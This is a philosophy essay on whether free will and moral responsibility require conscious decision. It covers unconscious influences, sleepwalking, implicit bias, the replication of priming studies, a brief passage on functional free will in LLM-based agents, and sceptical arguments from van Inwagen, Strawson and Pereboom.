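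The walk to work is good evidence that a voluntary action doesn't need a conscious act of will before it. It is weaker evidence for a wholly unconscious free will, because Zuriff knows that he is walking to work.

### Whose will it is

John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers who predicted button presses from brain scans, told a reporter that "it seems that the brain is making the decision before the person". Scientific American quotes this remark among several claims that free will doesn't exist. The remark makes sense only if the person is something other than her brain, or at least doesn't include the brain's unconscious activity.

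*Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008), published by Oxford's Practical Ethics, asks whether "we" in such claims means our conscious selves, our whole minds, or body, brain and mind together. If it means our whole minds, then Haynes and his colleagues discovered that we make decisions in several steps and become aware of them near the end. Noam Chomsky made a similar argument in a reply that a blogger published as *Chomsky on Humanism 2* (2009). He thought that Libet's experiments bear on where in mental processing people reach decisions, not on whether the will is free.

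Counting unconscious decisions as a person's own can look like a mere change of definition. Suppose that an unconscious part of Ruth has decided that she will move out of her flat, for reasons she has never considered and might reject if she did. One morning she finds herself signing the notice to her landlord. To her it is as if a stranger in her head had signed it. It doesn't seem to help to define "Ruth" so that it includes the stranger and then say that Ruth made the decision.

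Velmans ends his defence of the whole person with a joke. A defendant pleads that his conscious decision to commit a crime wasn't to blame, because his brain had determined it preconsciously. The judge accepts that the conscious decision is not guilty, "but we will have to jail your brain!" The defendant can't escape blame by treating his brain as somebody else. But a process happening inside a person isn't enough to make its results that person's choice. If the defendant had hit a passer-by during an epileptic seizure, the seizure would also have come from his brain, and the judge shouldn't jail him for that. So Velmans also needs his other condition, that the process makes informed choices in the light of the person's needs and goals.

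Treating Ruth's unconscious as a stranger in her head also creates a problem for people who identify her with her conscious self. She doesn't consciously select which thoughts come to mind when she deliberates. She simply thinks of the headaches, and then that they matter more than being tired. If a decision were foreign to her just because it began unconsciously, her conscious reasons would be foreign to her too, and very little would remain that counted as her.

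One way out is to think of the self as something that stands above these states. In *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, Knobe and Nichols call this the executive conception of the self. They contrast it with bodily and psychological conceptions, which identify a person with her body or her mental states. Knobe has compared the executive self to a king or queen who listens to all the arguments, thinks them over and then decides. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson accept that the self listens and thinks things over, but deny that it is separate from the processes that make it up. That seems right, because otherwise we would have to ask how the queen makes up her mind, and whether she is conscious of how she does it.

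### An alien hand, a habit and a night's sleep

Hardly anyone would call the movements of an alien hand the patient's free actions, though they closely resemble unconscious will. They have goals, and the patient has no sense of willing them. Bayne describes cases in which the hand lifted a cup of tea that the patient knew was too hot to drink, or took hold of the steering wheel while the patient was driving.

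If the agent is the conscious self, that is because the patient isn't conscious of willing the movements. If the agent is the whole person, it is because the movements are disconnected from nearly everything else about her. For example, she knows that the tea is too hot, but this doesn't affect what the hand does.

Bayne illustrates what is missing with the example of someone who has sworn off sugar but reaches for a doughnut at an office party. She is being weak-willed, but she is still the one reaching. If you told her that the doughnut was poisoned, or offered her a million dollars to resist, she would leave it alone. Bayne knows of no evidence that a warning or offer like this would affect an alien hand, which the patient would have to restrain physically.

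This is a good test of whether an action belongs to a person, and it doesn't mention consciousness. Bayne thinks that consciousness is required anyway. He defines a volition as an active mental event that starts and guides behaviour, and argues that it is something the person does, not something a part of her does. It must therefore be able to help coordinate her behaviour with her judgements, intentions and desires. He says that only conscious representations can do this directly, so there are no unconscious volitions.

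The argument depends on the claim that only conscious representations can do this. Bayne supports the claim with an analogy to perception. Something Ruth sees unconsciously may speed up or slow down her thinking, but she has to be conscious of it to bring it into contact with her judgements and intentions. Perhaps the same is true of volition. The alien hand can't establish that, though, because its movements are both unconscious and cut off from the patient's aims, and either fact could disqualify them.

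When Ruth bumps into someone, she says "sorry" out of habit, without thinking. The Practical Ethics article considers actions like this just as free as any others, and adds that an apology would probably be less honest if one had to deliberate over it. Bayne agrees that people who pace or doodle while they think are doing these things themselves, since someone pacing would surely stop if she saw a venomous snake in the corner. But he also thinks that she is aware, in the background, that she is pacing. Because her pacing responds to what she knows and she has some awareness of it, it counts as her own action on both views of the agent.

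A useful example would be a process that responds to Ruth's reasons while she is aware of nothing. Suppose that on Sunday night she can't decide whether to move out. The rent is high and her flatmate is still annoyed with her, but she likes the kitchen. She goes to sleep undecided and wakes up on Monday knowing that she is going to move.

If Ruth is the whole person, whether she made this decision depends on what happened overnight. If her brain went on weighing the rent against the kitchen, and would have reached the opposite decision had the rent been lower, then she decided in her sleep. If a stray burst of activity determined the outcome, she didn't. Deecke would probably suspect the stray burst. He thinks that random impulses from the brain stem set off dreams, and that people shouldn't expect much creative work from dreams. The chemist August Kekulé came upon the ring structure of benzene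 in a dream, but Deecke calls this an exception and says it was a short daydream after intense thought about the problem. So it is uncertain how often people decide things in their sleep, though the idea isn't absurd.

If Ruth is only her conscious self, nobody decided anything on Sunday night. She woke with a strong inclination to move, and she decided when she thought it over and accepted it. People probably often decide this way. But suppose she starts looking for boxes without thinking it over. When her flatmate asks why, she mentions the rent and the row about the milk, which did in fact motivate her. It would be strange to say that she is carrying out someone else's decision.

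The whole-person view has an awkward consequence too. If someone had woken Ruth at four in the morning, she might have said sincerely that she hadn't made up her mind, and she would have been wrong. This is easier to accept, since friends sometimes know what a person is going to do before that person knows it. Bayne could accept part of it, because he allows that intentions can persist while a person isn't thinking about them. So by four o'clock Ruth could already have had an unconscious intention to move. But he would resist the idea that she formed it by deciding unconsciously.

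On balance, the whole-person view handles these cases better, as long as it requires the process to respond to the person's reasons. This leaves open whether Ruth could deserve blame for a decision she wasn't aware of making.

### Compatibilist and libertarian versions

Velmans is a compatibilist. He assumes that the processes behind decisions follow determinate principles, and describes his view as "a form of determinism that is compatible with experienced free will". He therefore accepts both free will and determinism, while denying that conscious experiences make people's choices. Like Wegner, he assumes determinism rather than inferring it from anything about consciousness. His theory would still hold if determinism were false. If chance occasionally affected Ruth's overnight weighing slightly, the result would still depend mostly on the rent and the kitchen.

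A libertarian version also requires the unconscious process to be undetermined, so that with exactly the same past and laws of nature, Ruth could have woken up resolved to stay. The biologist Martin Heisenberg came close to such a view in a 2009 essay in *Nature*, which Information Philosopher quotes at length. He complained that the debate had concentrated on humans and on "conscious free will", although animals also start actions of their own accord.

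Heisenberg's simplest example is the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims forward when its flagellum, a sort of tail, turns one way, and tumbles to face a random direction when the flagellum turns the other way. Its sensors adjust this random walk so that the bacterium tends to find food. Heisenberg thought that animal brains select actions in a similar way, with chance helping to generate options and more lawful processes evaluating them. He reported that fruit flies can solve problems that no fly has ever faced. None of this requires anything like human consciousness.

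But all of it may be determined. Heisenberg called the tumbling random because it doesn't depend on external stimuli, but causes inside the bacterium could still determine it. Even if they don't, nobody thinks a bacterium deserves credit for finding sugar.

But an undetermined event by itself is only chance, as in the coin-flip world. Suppose such an event in Ruth's sleeping brain settled whether she wanted to move. If we could rewind Sunday night a hundred times, she would wake up wanting to move on about fifty of those mornings. Her reasons and character would be the same every time up to the event, so nothing about her would explain the difference. Libertarians face a similar worry about luck with conscious choices, but they have more ways to answer it in that case.

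Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, defines a libertarian free decision as one that is undetermined and is non-random because it is undetermined. Non-random here means roughly that the person controls the decision or is its author. Balaguer looks for such decisions among what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has conscious reasons for several options, feels that the options are tied for best, and just chooses.

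If Ruth is torn between tea and coffee, her conscious reasons give each a probability of about 0.5. On Balaguer's account, her choice is wholly undetermined only if the complete state of the world and the laws of nature leave those probabilities unchanged at the moment of choice, and nothing else significantly influences which drink she picks. He argues that the choice is then hers, because nothing outside her conscious reasons and thought made it for her. If an unconscious compulsion had raised the probability of tea to 0.9, the compulsion would have partly determined her choice.

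So the unconscious process that Velmans counts as part of Ruth is, for Balaguer, an outside influence on her. It wouldn't help to make that process undetermined. If a chance event in her brain settled on tea eight seconds before she consciously chose it, nothing would be left open by the time she chose. (Balaguer isn't imagining a soul that hovers over the brain. He thinks that conscious decisions are themselves neural events, and he is happy for earlier events to determine that Ruth will make a decision and which drinks she will consider. Only the drink she picks has to be open.)

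A libertarian could try to adapt this argument to the whole person and say that an undetermined event in Ruth's sleep is her choice as long as nothing outside her whole mind influenced it. That view is consistent, but Balaguer defines torn decisions by what they are like for the person making them. In a torn decision, Ruth is aware of the tie and experiences settling it. If she is asleep, there are only two sets of motives and an event that happens to favour one of them, and the libertarian still has to explain why that event is something she did.

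## Consciousness as a condition of free will

If Ruth decided in her sleep to move out, she had no chance to reconsider until she woke up. People also hesitate to blame someone for something she didn't know she was doing. Both points suggest that free will requires some kind of consciousness, but philosophers disagree about what a person has to be conscious of.

The philosopher Stephen Morris sets one of the strictest conditions for free will. He thinks that consciousness must directly cause the specific action, including when and how it happens. He imagines two men in parallel worlds who have consciously formed the same plan to rob a bank. As they stand outside, one man's brain makes him go in and the other's makes him go home, without any help from conscious will. Morris concludes that neither man acted freely, because each had conscious control only over the general plan.

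The example is persuasive partly because it omits why the second man went home. If he had unconsciously noticed children inside, and would have gone in otherwise, going home looks much more like something he did. Morris's requirement would also mean that a pianist plays almost no notes freely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that theorists who require consciousness at the moment of decision have not yet explained what difference it would make.

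### Five kinds of awareness

Mudrik and colleagues, a team of scientists and philosophers, distinguish five ways in which consciousness can be involved in a decision.

| Kind of consciousness | Ruth's choice of tea | What Mudrik and colleagues think |
|---|---|---|
| Being conscious at all | She is awake and having experiences | Arguably necessary |
| Awareness of what influences the decision | She knows about her headaches and notices that she is tired | Some of it seems important when people decide for reasons |
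| Awareness of the outcome | She knows that she has settled on tea | Seems important |
| Awareness of how the influences shaped the outcome | She knows that she chose tea because of the headaches | Its absence is the main potential threat to freedom |
| Awareness of the deciding itself | She notices that she is making up her mind | People don't seem to need the further awareness that they are deciding consciously |

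Requiring awareness of every influence would be excessive, because Ruth would have to know what had kept her awake, what had caused that, and so on.

They give two reasons why awareness might matter. One is control, the ability to make things turn out the way you want. If Ruth doesn't know that she has decided on tea, she can't reconsider. The other is reasons-responsiveness. If she doesn't notice her flatmate's name on the milk carton, she can't treat it as a reason to leave the milk alone.

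By these standards, a decision Ruth made in her sleep would probably not be free. Velmans's preconscious choices are harder to rule out, since the person is awake and learns what she has chosen almost at once. The argument from control seems to require only that she learn this in time to change her mind.

### Levy and the global workspace

Neil Levy (2014), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral character. If Ruth takes the milk her flatmate was saving, she deserves blame only if she is conscious of something like that fact, but she doesn't have to be conscious of starting to reach for the carton. According to Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy therefore considers the work of Libet and Wegner irrelevant to responsibility.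 He wants conscious deliberation to affect what people do, and he thinks their experiments don't threaten this.

By "conscious", Levy means that the information is available to the person. She must be able to recall it easily, given ordinary cues and without a leading question, and it must actually be shaping what she thinks or does at the time. His argument relies on the global workspace theory of consciousness, and goes roughly like this:

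1. The brain contains many partly separate systems, for such things as memory, planning and speech.
2. Unconscious information reaches only a few of them.
3. When information becomes conscious, the brain broadcasts it to a wide range of them.
4. Only then can the person check it against the full range of her beliefs, values and goals.
5. So only actions whose moral character she is conscious of can express what she cares about, and only over their moral character does she have the control that responsibility requires.

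Levy's most dramatic example is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who got up from his couch one night in 1987 and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks had a history of sleepwalking, and two sleep studies found abnormalities. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

Levy thinks that sleepwalkers follow action scripts, chains of practised movements in which each triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. These scripts can be elaborate. One woman who had taken a sleeping pill sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and remembered nothing afterwards. But scripts respond only to cues learned through practice. Parks could follow the road, but he was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person who was begging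 him to stop, so his values could not affect what he did.

King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, agree that Parks wasn't responsible but explain it differently. During sleepwalking, pathways for sensation and movement are active while most of the cortex, including areas involved in making decisions, stays shut down. Much of the brain's machinery for evaluating things is inactive too. Parks therefore lost his values and his awareness together, so his case, like that of the alien hand, can't show which loss excuses the person.

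Levy's other main example avoids this problem because everyone in it was awake. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to rate two candidates for police chief, one streetwise but lacking formal education and the other well educated but not streetwise. Some people read that the streetwise candidate was a man and the educated one a woman, and others read the reverse. Both groups rated the man as better qualified and gave more weight to whichever quality he had.

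Levy thinks that if these people would have rejected their choice had they recognised it as sexist, they weren't directly responsible for its sexism. They consciously assessed a criterion such as knowing the streets, which is a plausible thing to want in a police chief, but they never checked the preference that had led them to that criterion.

*Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, suggests in reply that an unconscious attitude may still belong to a person if it would have become conscious when her other attitudes demanded it. King and Carruthers go further and think that biases may be ordinary attitudes that people don't acknowledge. They point out that the gap between measured biases and professed opinions shrinks when people have to answer quickly. They also doubt that a single low-level association could drive something as complicated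 as a hiring decision. Someone who rejects a good candidate has misjudged her, and King and Carruthers think others can reasonably blame him for it.

I think Levy is right that the raters are less blameworthy than someone who knowingly prefers men, but he goes too far in excusing them altogether. They were awake, they had the relevant facts in front of them, and they could have asked themselves whether they would apply the same standard to a woman.

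### Forgetting the milk

Suppose Ruth's flatmate tells her on Sunday that she is saving the milk. On Monday Ruth forgets and pours it into her tea. By Levy's standard Ruth isn't directly to blame, because she wasn't conscious of the fact that made this wrong. But her flatmate will probably still be annoyed, and Ruth will probably apologise *for* forgetting.

The philosopher George Sher thinks that such reactions can be justified. King and Carruthers mention his example of someone who takes a dog along on errands on a hot day and forgets it in the car. Sher argues that people can be responsible for lapses like this because the lapses come from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are.

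Someone who requires consciousness can instead trace the blame back to an earlier conscious choice. Perhaps Ruth consciously decided on Sunday not to bother putting a note on the carton. King and Carruthers object that she may have forgotten to write a note, which would be another lapse to explain. They also object that the earlier choice is often much less serious than the later lapse. For example, taking a dog on errands on a hot day is a little careless, but leaving it in the car could kill it.

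King and Carruthers also have a theory of how forgetting can reflect what a person cares about. At a noisy party, people can follow one conversation and still hear their own name in another. King and Carruthers take this to show that the brain unconsciously monitors what a person isn't attending to and evaluates whether it matters enough to draw their attention.

King and Carruthers apply this to an example of Levy's, in which a woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to see friends that evening. While dressing, she picks out the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge that it is her anniversary apparently influences her choice, but Levy denies that this makes her responsible for forgetting, because she can't easily bring that knowledge to mind. King and Carruthers suggest that the calendar or the wedding photos in the hall may have activated the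 knowledge several times, and that each time her brain may have judged it less important than what she was doing. If so, her forgetting reflects her priorities, and her husband has some reason to be hurt. He has less reason if she was busy with serious problems at work than if she was busy with her fantasy football team.

This theory has harsh implications, as King and Carruthers recognise. When a parent forgets a small child in a hot car, the parent's knowledge that the child is there may have become active but lost the competition for attention to a meeting. If so, the theory implies that the parent may have lacked proper concern for the child at that moment. I find that hard to accept. Attention often goes to what is urgent or habitual, so it is a poor measure of love. King and Carruthers also admit that in most actual cases nobody knows which beliefs became active, so we could rarely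 use their theory to tell whether a particular lapse expressed a person's values. But the theory does show that forgetting *can* express them, which is enough to cast doubt on a strict consciousness requirement.

### Huckleberry Finn's reasons

Arpaly (2002) argues in *Moral Worth* that people can deserve praise for acting on reasons they don't recognise. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, the white boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, finds no excuse for it and resolves to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay bad.

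On one reading, Huck is merely squeamish and does the right thing by accident. Arpaly prefers a reading on which Huck's time with Jim has led him to perceive Jim as a person like himself, although he has never consciously concluded this. He even surprises himself by apologising to Jim. If this perception is what stops him, he is acting for the reason that makes his action right, though he doesn't know that it is a moral reason.

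Arpaly thinks praise depends on acting for the reasons that make an act right, and that wanting to do the right thing isn't enough. She imagines an extremist named Ron who would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he thinks it is wrong to kill Jews, though not people in general. Ron refrains because he believes he ought to, but his reason has nothing to do with what makes killing her wrong, so in her view he deserves no praise.

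The depth of the person's concern matters too. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, complained of attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he considered a weakness and usually overcame with ease. Suppose one evening he was too tired to resist his compassion and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Arpaly thinks he would deserve much less praise than Huck, even if he acted for the same reasons.

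King and Carruthers think Levy must deny that people deserve praise in cases like Huck's. But a defender of Levy could question whether Huck's reasons are really unconscious. Huck knows that Jim is his friend and will lose his freedom if he is caught. He doesn't realize that such facts make it right to help. So his case is strong evidence that people can act well without knowing it, but weaker evidence that they can do so without being conscious of the relevant facts. One could also say that Huck deserves no blame for protecting Jim, but that this doesn't mean he deserves praise.

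Arpaly's account also concerns motives more than control. Even if she is right about Huck's motives, someone who thinks free will requires a special kind of control could still ask whether he had that control.

### Unconscious control

In the National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010), Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argue that control can be unconscious. They are replying to the philosopher John Doris, who thinks people often have an excuse for what they do because trivial features of a situation affect them so strongly. In one study that Doris cites, passers-by who had just found a dime were 22 times as likely as others to help a woman who had dropped some papers.

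Suhler and Churchland start with skilled action, such as driving. A practised driver attends to where she is going and to unexpected hazards, and works the pedals by habit. She has more control than a learner who thinks about every movement. They also note that thoughts about unfinished goals keep intruding while people do something else, which suggests that unconscious processes help people stick to their goals.

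They propose to define control in terms of the brain. The structures involved in control have to be intact and regulating behaviour in the usual way, and the chemicals on which those structures depend have to be at suitable levels. No single chemical has to be at its ideal level, because what matters is the combination. As a toy example, let *a* and *b* be the deviations of two chemicals from normal, measured so that 1 is the most a person can tolerate in either one alone, and suppose that she is in control if

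a² + b² ≤ 1.

If her deviations are 0.8 and 0.5, their squares add up to 0.89, so she is in control. If they are 0.8 and 0.7, the sum is 1.13, so she isn't, although she could tolerate either deviation alone. Terror can push someone out of the region of control, as when a captured spy sees the instruments of torture. Finding a dime presumably doesn't have that effect, so Suhler and Churchland conclude that people in most of these experiments are in control.

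Levy replied in a comment that this is control in the psychologist's sense, meaning that the process is directed at a goal and resists disturbance. He thinks freedom requires more. When a decision is unconscious, only some of the mechanisms that make up the person contribute to it, and they may serve a goal she would reject, such as a racist one. He makes an exception for habits, as long as she was conscious of their goals while learning them. This exception covers most of Suhler and Churchland's examples of skill, so his view is closer to theirs than it first appears.

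In another comment, Nahmias agrees with them that control is often unconscious, especially in actions people have planned and practised. But he thinks they have missed the real threat, which is that influences can lead people to act against what they themselves would accept as good reasons and then invent a justification.

The philosopher Martin Roth partly defends Suhler and Churchland. People's conscious opinions about which reasons matter can also be mistaken, and unconscious processes may respond to something important that those opinions leave out. Huck would be a good example. But the people who rated the police chiefs favoured the man even though they presumably had intact frontal lobes and normal brain chemistry. A healthy brain may be necessary for control over one's decisions, but it can't be sufficient for responding well to reasons.

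Accounts that leave consciousness out also have to deal with systems that may have no experiences. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that agents built from large language models, with added memory and the ability to plan and act, have what he calls functional free will, meaning that they act on intentions, have genuine alternatives and control their actions. He builds on the philosopher Christian List. In List (2024), *Can AI systems have free will?*, the test is whether we can't adequately explain what a system does without treating it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls the resulting actions. One of Martela's examples is Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft by setting itself goals and revising its plans. If Voyager passes List's test, it has functional free will whether or not it experiences anything. Levy's requirement wouldn't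 necessarily exclude a system without experiences, because it concerns the availability of information, which he grants such a system could have. Requiring that a free agent be able to have experiences would exclude it, but Mudrik and colleagues call this requirement only arguably necessary and don't defend it at length. Someone who leaves consciousness out can accept that Voyager has functional free will and still deny that it deserves blame, on the grounds that choosing between ways to find diamonds doesn't require any grasp of moral reasons.

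### The evidence on unconscious influences

Mudrik and colleagues reviewed about 60 papers on unconscious influences. In most of these studies, people were unaware of how some factor had affected their decision, even if they were aware of the factor itself. For example, shoppers can see that a snack is in the middle of the display without realising that this is partly why they picked it. Many of the best-known findings have not held up well.

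| Influence | Original finding | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number that people have just seen affects what they will pay, or the sentence they think a crime deserves | Replications found much smaller effects, and the effect appears only when the number seems informative |
| Nudges | People are more likely to become organ donors if that is the default | A meta-analysis found that nudges in general work less well than the original studies suggested |
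| Priming | Cues such as food smells affect what people choose | A replication found no effect of food smells on food choice |
| Ego depletion | People who have just exercised self-control have less of it left | Two attempts, in 23 and 36 laboratories with more than 5,000 participants in total, failed to reproduce the effect |
| Hunger | Judges grant parole more often at the start of the day or after a meal break | Prisoners with lawyers went first in each session, which could explain the pattern |

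The failure of ego depletion also affects Suhler and Churchland's explanation of why automatic control is valuable, which relied on the idea that conscious self-control is a limited resource. Their argument from skills doesn't depend on that idea.

Research on subliminal priming, in which people see a word or image too briefly to notice it, has another problem. Researchers have to establish that people didn't notice the word or image, but some didn't check this on every trial, or checked it with different people. The reported effects on choices that matter are also usually small. In some studies, hidden cues steered people towards a particular brand of drink, but only if they were already thirsty.

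The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports similar doubts about implicit bias. Different measures agree only modestly and predict behaviour poorly. People also have a reasonable idea of their own biases, so the biases may not be unconscious. King and Carruthers point out that even small effects can add up over time and across many people. These doubts make it riskier to assume that hidden biases control most decisions, but they don't refute the police-chief study, which measured people's judgements directly.

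### Freedom by degrees

Mudrik and colleagues set these problems aside and ask what would follow if all the findings were real. They answer that people would be less free in particular cases but would still have free will.

They reason that control and responsiveness to reasons both come in degrees. Suppose that a judge sentences a dangerous black defendant to seven years, but would have given an equally dangerous white defendant five years and a harmless white defendant two. The judge is responding partly to danger to the public, which is a good reason for a longer sentence, and partly to race, which isn't a reason for one. The decision is less free than it would have been without the bias, but freer than if race alone had determined the sentence. To refute free will in general, an experiment would have to show that people can never respond to reasons or control what they do, and none of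 these experiments comes close to showing that.

This seems right to me, although nobody yet has a good way to measure the degrees. It also explains why effects on arbitrary choices matter less. If Ruth takes the tea bag nearest her hand from a box of identical ones, she isn't ignoring any reason to take another.

A harder case is an experiment in which Princeton seminarians walked across campus to give a talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning. Of those told to take their time, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those told they were late. Assuming that being late made nobody more likely to stop, it changed what about 53 in every 100 of them did. Levy thinks they remained responsible, because they knew what they were doing and the pressure only made their values more selfish. Nahmias finds the result troubling, because those who walked past would probably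 not accept being a little late as a good enough reason. Both may be partly right, since the seminarians could have stopped, but the hurry made it harder for them to act on what they believed. They also knew they were in a hurry, so being conscious of an influence doesn't guarantee that a person will resist it.

Mudrik and colleagues describe two results that would show a particular choice to be unfree. In one, a hidden word or image would make people choose against their conscious preferences in a decision they cared about, and they would be unable to resist even after learning of it. In the other, people would keep giving in to a nudge they knew about and had good reason to resist. So far the evidence doesn't suggest that people are this helpless, and in at least one study people overcame a prime once they knew about it. Learning about such influences can therefore make people freer. If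 Ruth discovers that she tends to take whatever is at the front of the cupboard, she can put the coffee at the back.

Mudrik and colleagues also say that their argument doesn't depend on whether determinism is true, because unconscious influences could be deterministic or not. If Ruth chooses tea more often when it is at the front of the cupboard, she is responding to its position as well as to her headaches, whether or not anything determines her choice.

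## Denying free will outright, with and without determinism

Suppose that one morning no hidden influence affects Ruth. She sees her flatmate's name on the milk carton, thinks about it and decides to use the milk anyway, and her conscious decision moves her hand. Free will sceptics think that even then she lacks free will. They accept that she made a choice and had reasons for it, but deny that anyone ever has the control that would make them deserve indignation just for what they did.

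Free will sceptics are a minority among philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Free Will Skepticism*, very few of them rely on the idea that conscious thoughts have no effects. In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, Pereboom and Caruso, who are sceptics themselves, reject arguments based on this idea. They grant that the will causes actions, but deny that this gives people enough control to be free.

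### The consequence argument

The traditional case against free will is that determinism is true and would rule it out. Determinism is usually thought to rule out free will because nobody controls the remote past or the laws of nature. In 1983, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen made this argument more carefully in what is known as the consequence argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives a formal version. Let N(p) mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. Van Inwagen used two rules:

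- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then N(p).
- Beta: if N(p) and N(if p then q), then N(q).

Beta sounds plausible. For example, if nobody has any choice about the sun's exploding, or about the fact that life on earth will end if it does, then nobody has any choice about life on earth ending.

Now let H be the complete state of the world before there were any people, L the laws of nature, and P the fact that Ruth takes the milk. The argument assumes determinism and continues as follows:

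1. It is logically necessary that if H, then if L, then P. (This follows from determinism.)
2. So N(if H, then if L, then P), by Alpha.
3. N(H), because nobody has any choice about the remote past.
4. So N(if L, then P), by Beta.
5. N(L), because nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
6. So N(P), by Beta. Nobody, including Ruth, ever had any choice about her taking the milk.

Van Inwagen's argument assumes determinism, so it can show only that people lack free will if determinism is true. Van Inwagen is a libertarian. Someone who accepts both the argument and determinism is a hard determinist.

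Compatibilists at first rejected Beta. Suppose that having a choice about something means that if you had tried to make it go differently, you would have succeeded. Ruth couldn't have changed the past or the laws by trying, but if she had tried to leave the milk alone, she would have succeeded. On this reading, steps 3 and 5 are true and step 6 is false, so Beta must be invalid. Incompatibilists replied that Beta is more plausible than any such account of choice.

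In 1996, McKay and Johnson published an objection to Beta that doesn't rely on compatibilism. Suppose Ruth has a fair coin in her pocket and never tosses it. The coin doesn't land heads, and she has no choice about that, because she couldn't have made it land heads even by tossing it. For the same reason, she has no choice about its not landing tails. But she has a choice about whether it lands *neither* heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it. If Beta were valid, she would have no choice about that either.

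Van Inwagen conceded the point and redefined N(p) to mean that nobody could ever have done anything such that p might then have been false. This solves the problem, because if Ruth had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads.

Compatibilists can still reject the claims about the past and the laws, as the philosopher David Lewis did in 1981. If determinism is true and Ruth had left the milk alone, then either the past or the laws would have been different. That seems to give her an incredible power over one or the other. But suppose she missed the early bus because her alarm didn't go off. If she had caught the bus, her alarm would have gone off, but catching the bus wouldn't have *made* it go off. Lewis argued that compatibilists need only claim, similarly, that if Ruth had left the milk alone, something earlier would have been different, but she wouldn't have caused the difference.

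The bus example also supports incompatibilism, because once the alarm has failed to go off, it is natural to say that Ruth can't catch the early bus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis's reply saves compatibilists from absurdity, but that incompatibilists still have a point. It is hard to believe that people are able to do things they would do only if the past or the laws had been different. The dispute is about whether Ruth's abilities must be consistent with the whole past and all the laws, or whether it is enough that she can't causally affect either.

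### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, offers an argument for which "it makes no difference whether determinism is true or false". His target is a kind of responsibility so strong that it would at least make sense to suppose that people could justly go to heaven or hell for what they did. Applied to Ruth, the argument goes roughly like this:

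1. Ruth takes the milk because of the way she is. For example, she cares more about her tea than about her flatmate's plans.
2. To be ultimately responsible for taking it, she must be ultimately responsible for being that way, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. But to choose, she must already have had some values or preferences to choose by.
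5. To be responsible for those, she must have chosen them too, using still earlier values, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Chance doesn't make people more responsible for who they are. If a random event in Ruth's childhood made her slightly more selfish, she is no more responsible for that than for her genes.

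Step 3 requires a conscious choice, but Strawson doesn't think the problem is a lack of consciousness. He imagines someone who is about to spend her last ten-pound note on a cake when she meets a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. She is fully aware of her options, and it seems obvious to her that the choice is entirely up to her. Strawson thinks she would feel this even if she accepted his argument, and that the feeling would still be wrong. So his argument would be just as strong even if every conscious intention caused exactly the intended action.

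Strawson says that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years, but philosophers have been harder to persuade. Compatibilists reject step 2, because they think Ruth can be responsible for taking the milk however she came to be inconsiderate, as long as nothing like a threat, a compulsion or a hypnotist's command made her take it. Strawson replies that this is a weaker kind of responsibility than the one he is discussing. Many compatibilists agree, but add that nobody could have the stronger kind and that it isn't worth worrying about.

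So a lot depends on which kind ordinary blame requires. Ruth's flatmate wants to know whether it would be fair to resent Ruth, not whether Ruth deserves hell. She would probably ask if Ruth saw the name on the carton rather than if Ruth created her own character. This supports the compatibilists. But people sometimes become less sure that a criminal deserves to suffer when they learn about his terrible childhood, so something like step 2 has a place in ordinary thinking too.

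The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a related exchange. Mele and others suggest that an action can be up to a person even if her mental makeup isn't. A defender of Strawson answers that it is very hard to believe she could be responsible for an action if *nothing* that contributed to it was up to her.

The encyclopedia's entry on incompatibilism uses the term "impossibilism" for views like Strawson's. If impossibilists are right, nobody has free will in any possible world, whether or not determinism is true there. Their conclusion therefore can't be evidence for determinism.

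### Hard incompatibilism and the luck objection

Pereboom calls his position hard incompatibilism. He thinks people lack free will whether or not determinism is true, but unlike Strawson, he thinks free will is possible in principle. Caruso and Pereboom note in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that some sceptics consider this sort of responsibility incoherent, while others think only that the best philosophical and scientific theories give strong reasons to deny that people have it. Pereboom argues for the more modest view by trying to rule out each account on which people are free.

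Pereboom argues against compatibilism with four stories about a man named Plum who kills someone named White. In one of them, neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. Years later, as they intended, this reasoning leads him to decide to kill White. Plum can generally respond to moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him, so he seems to meet the usual compatibilist conditions. But many people find it implausible that he deserves blame. In the last story, nobody programmed Plum, and ordinary causes determine the same decision. Pereboom argues that this makes no relevant difference, because factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did in both stories.

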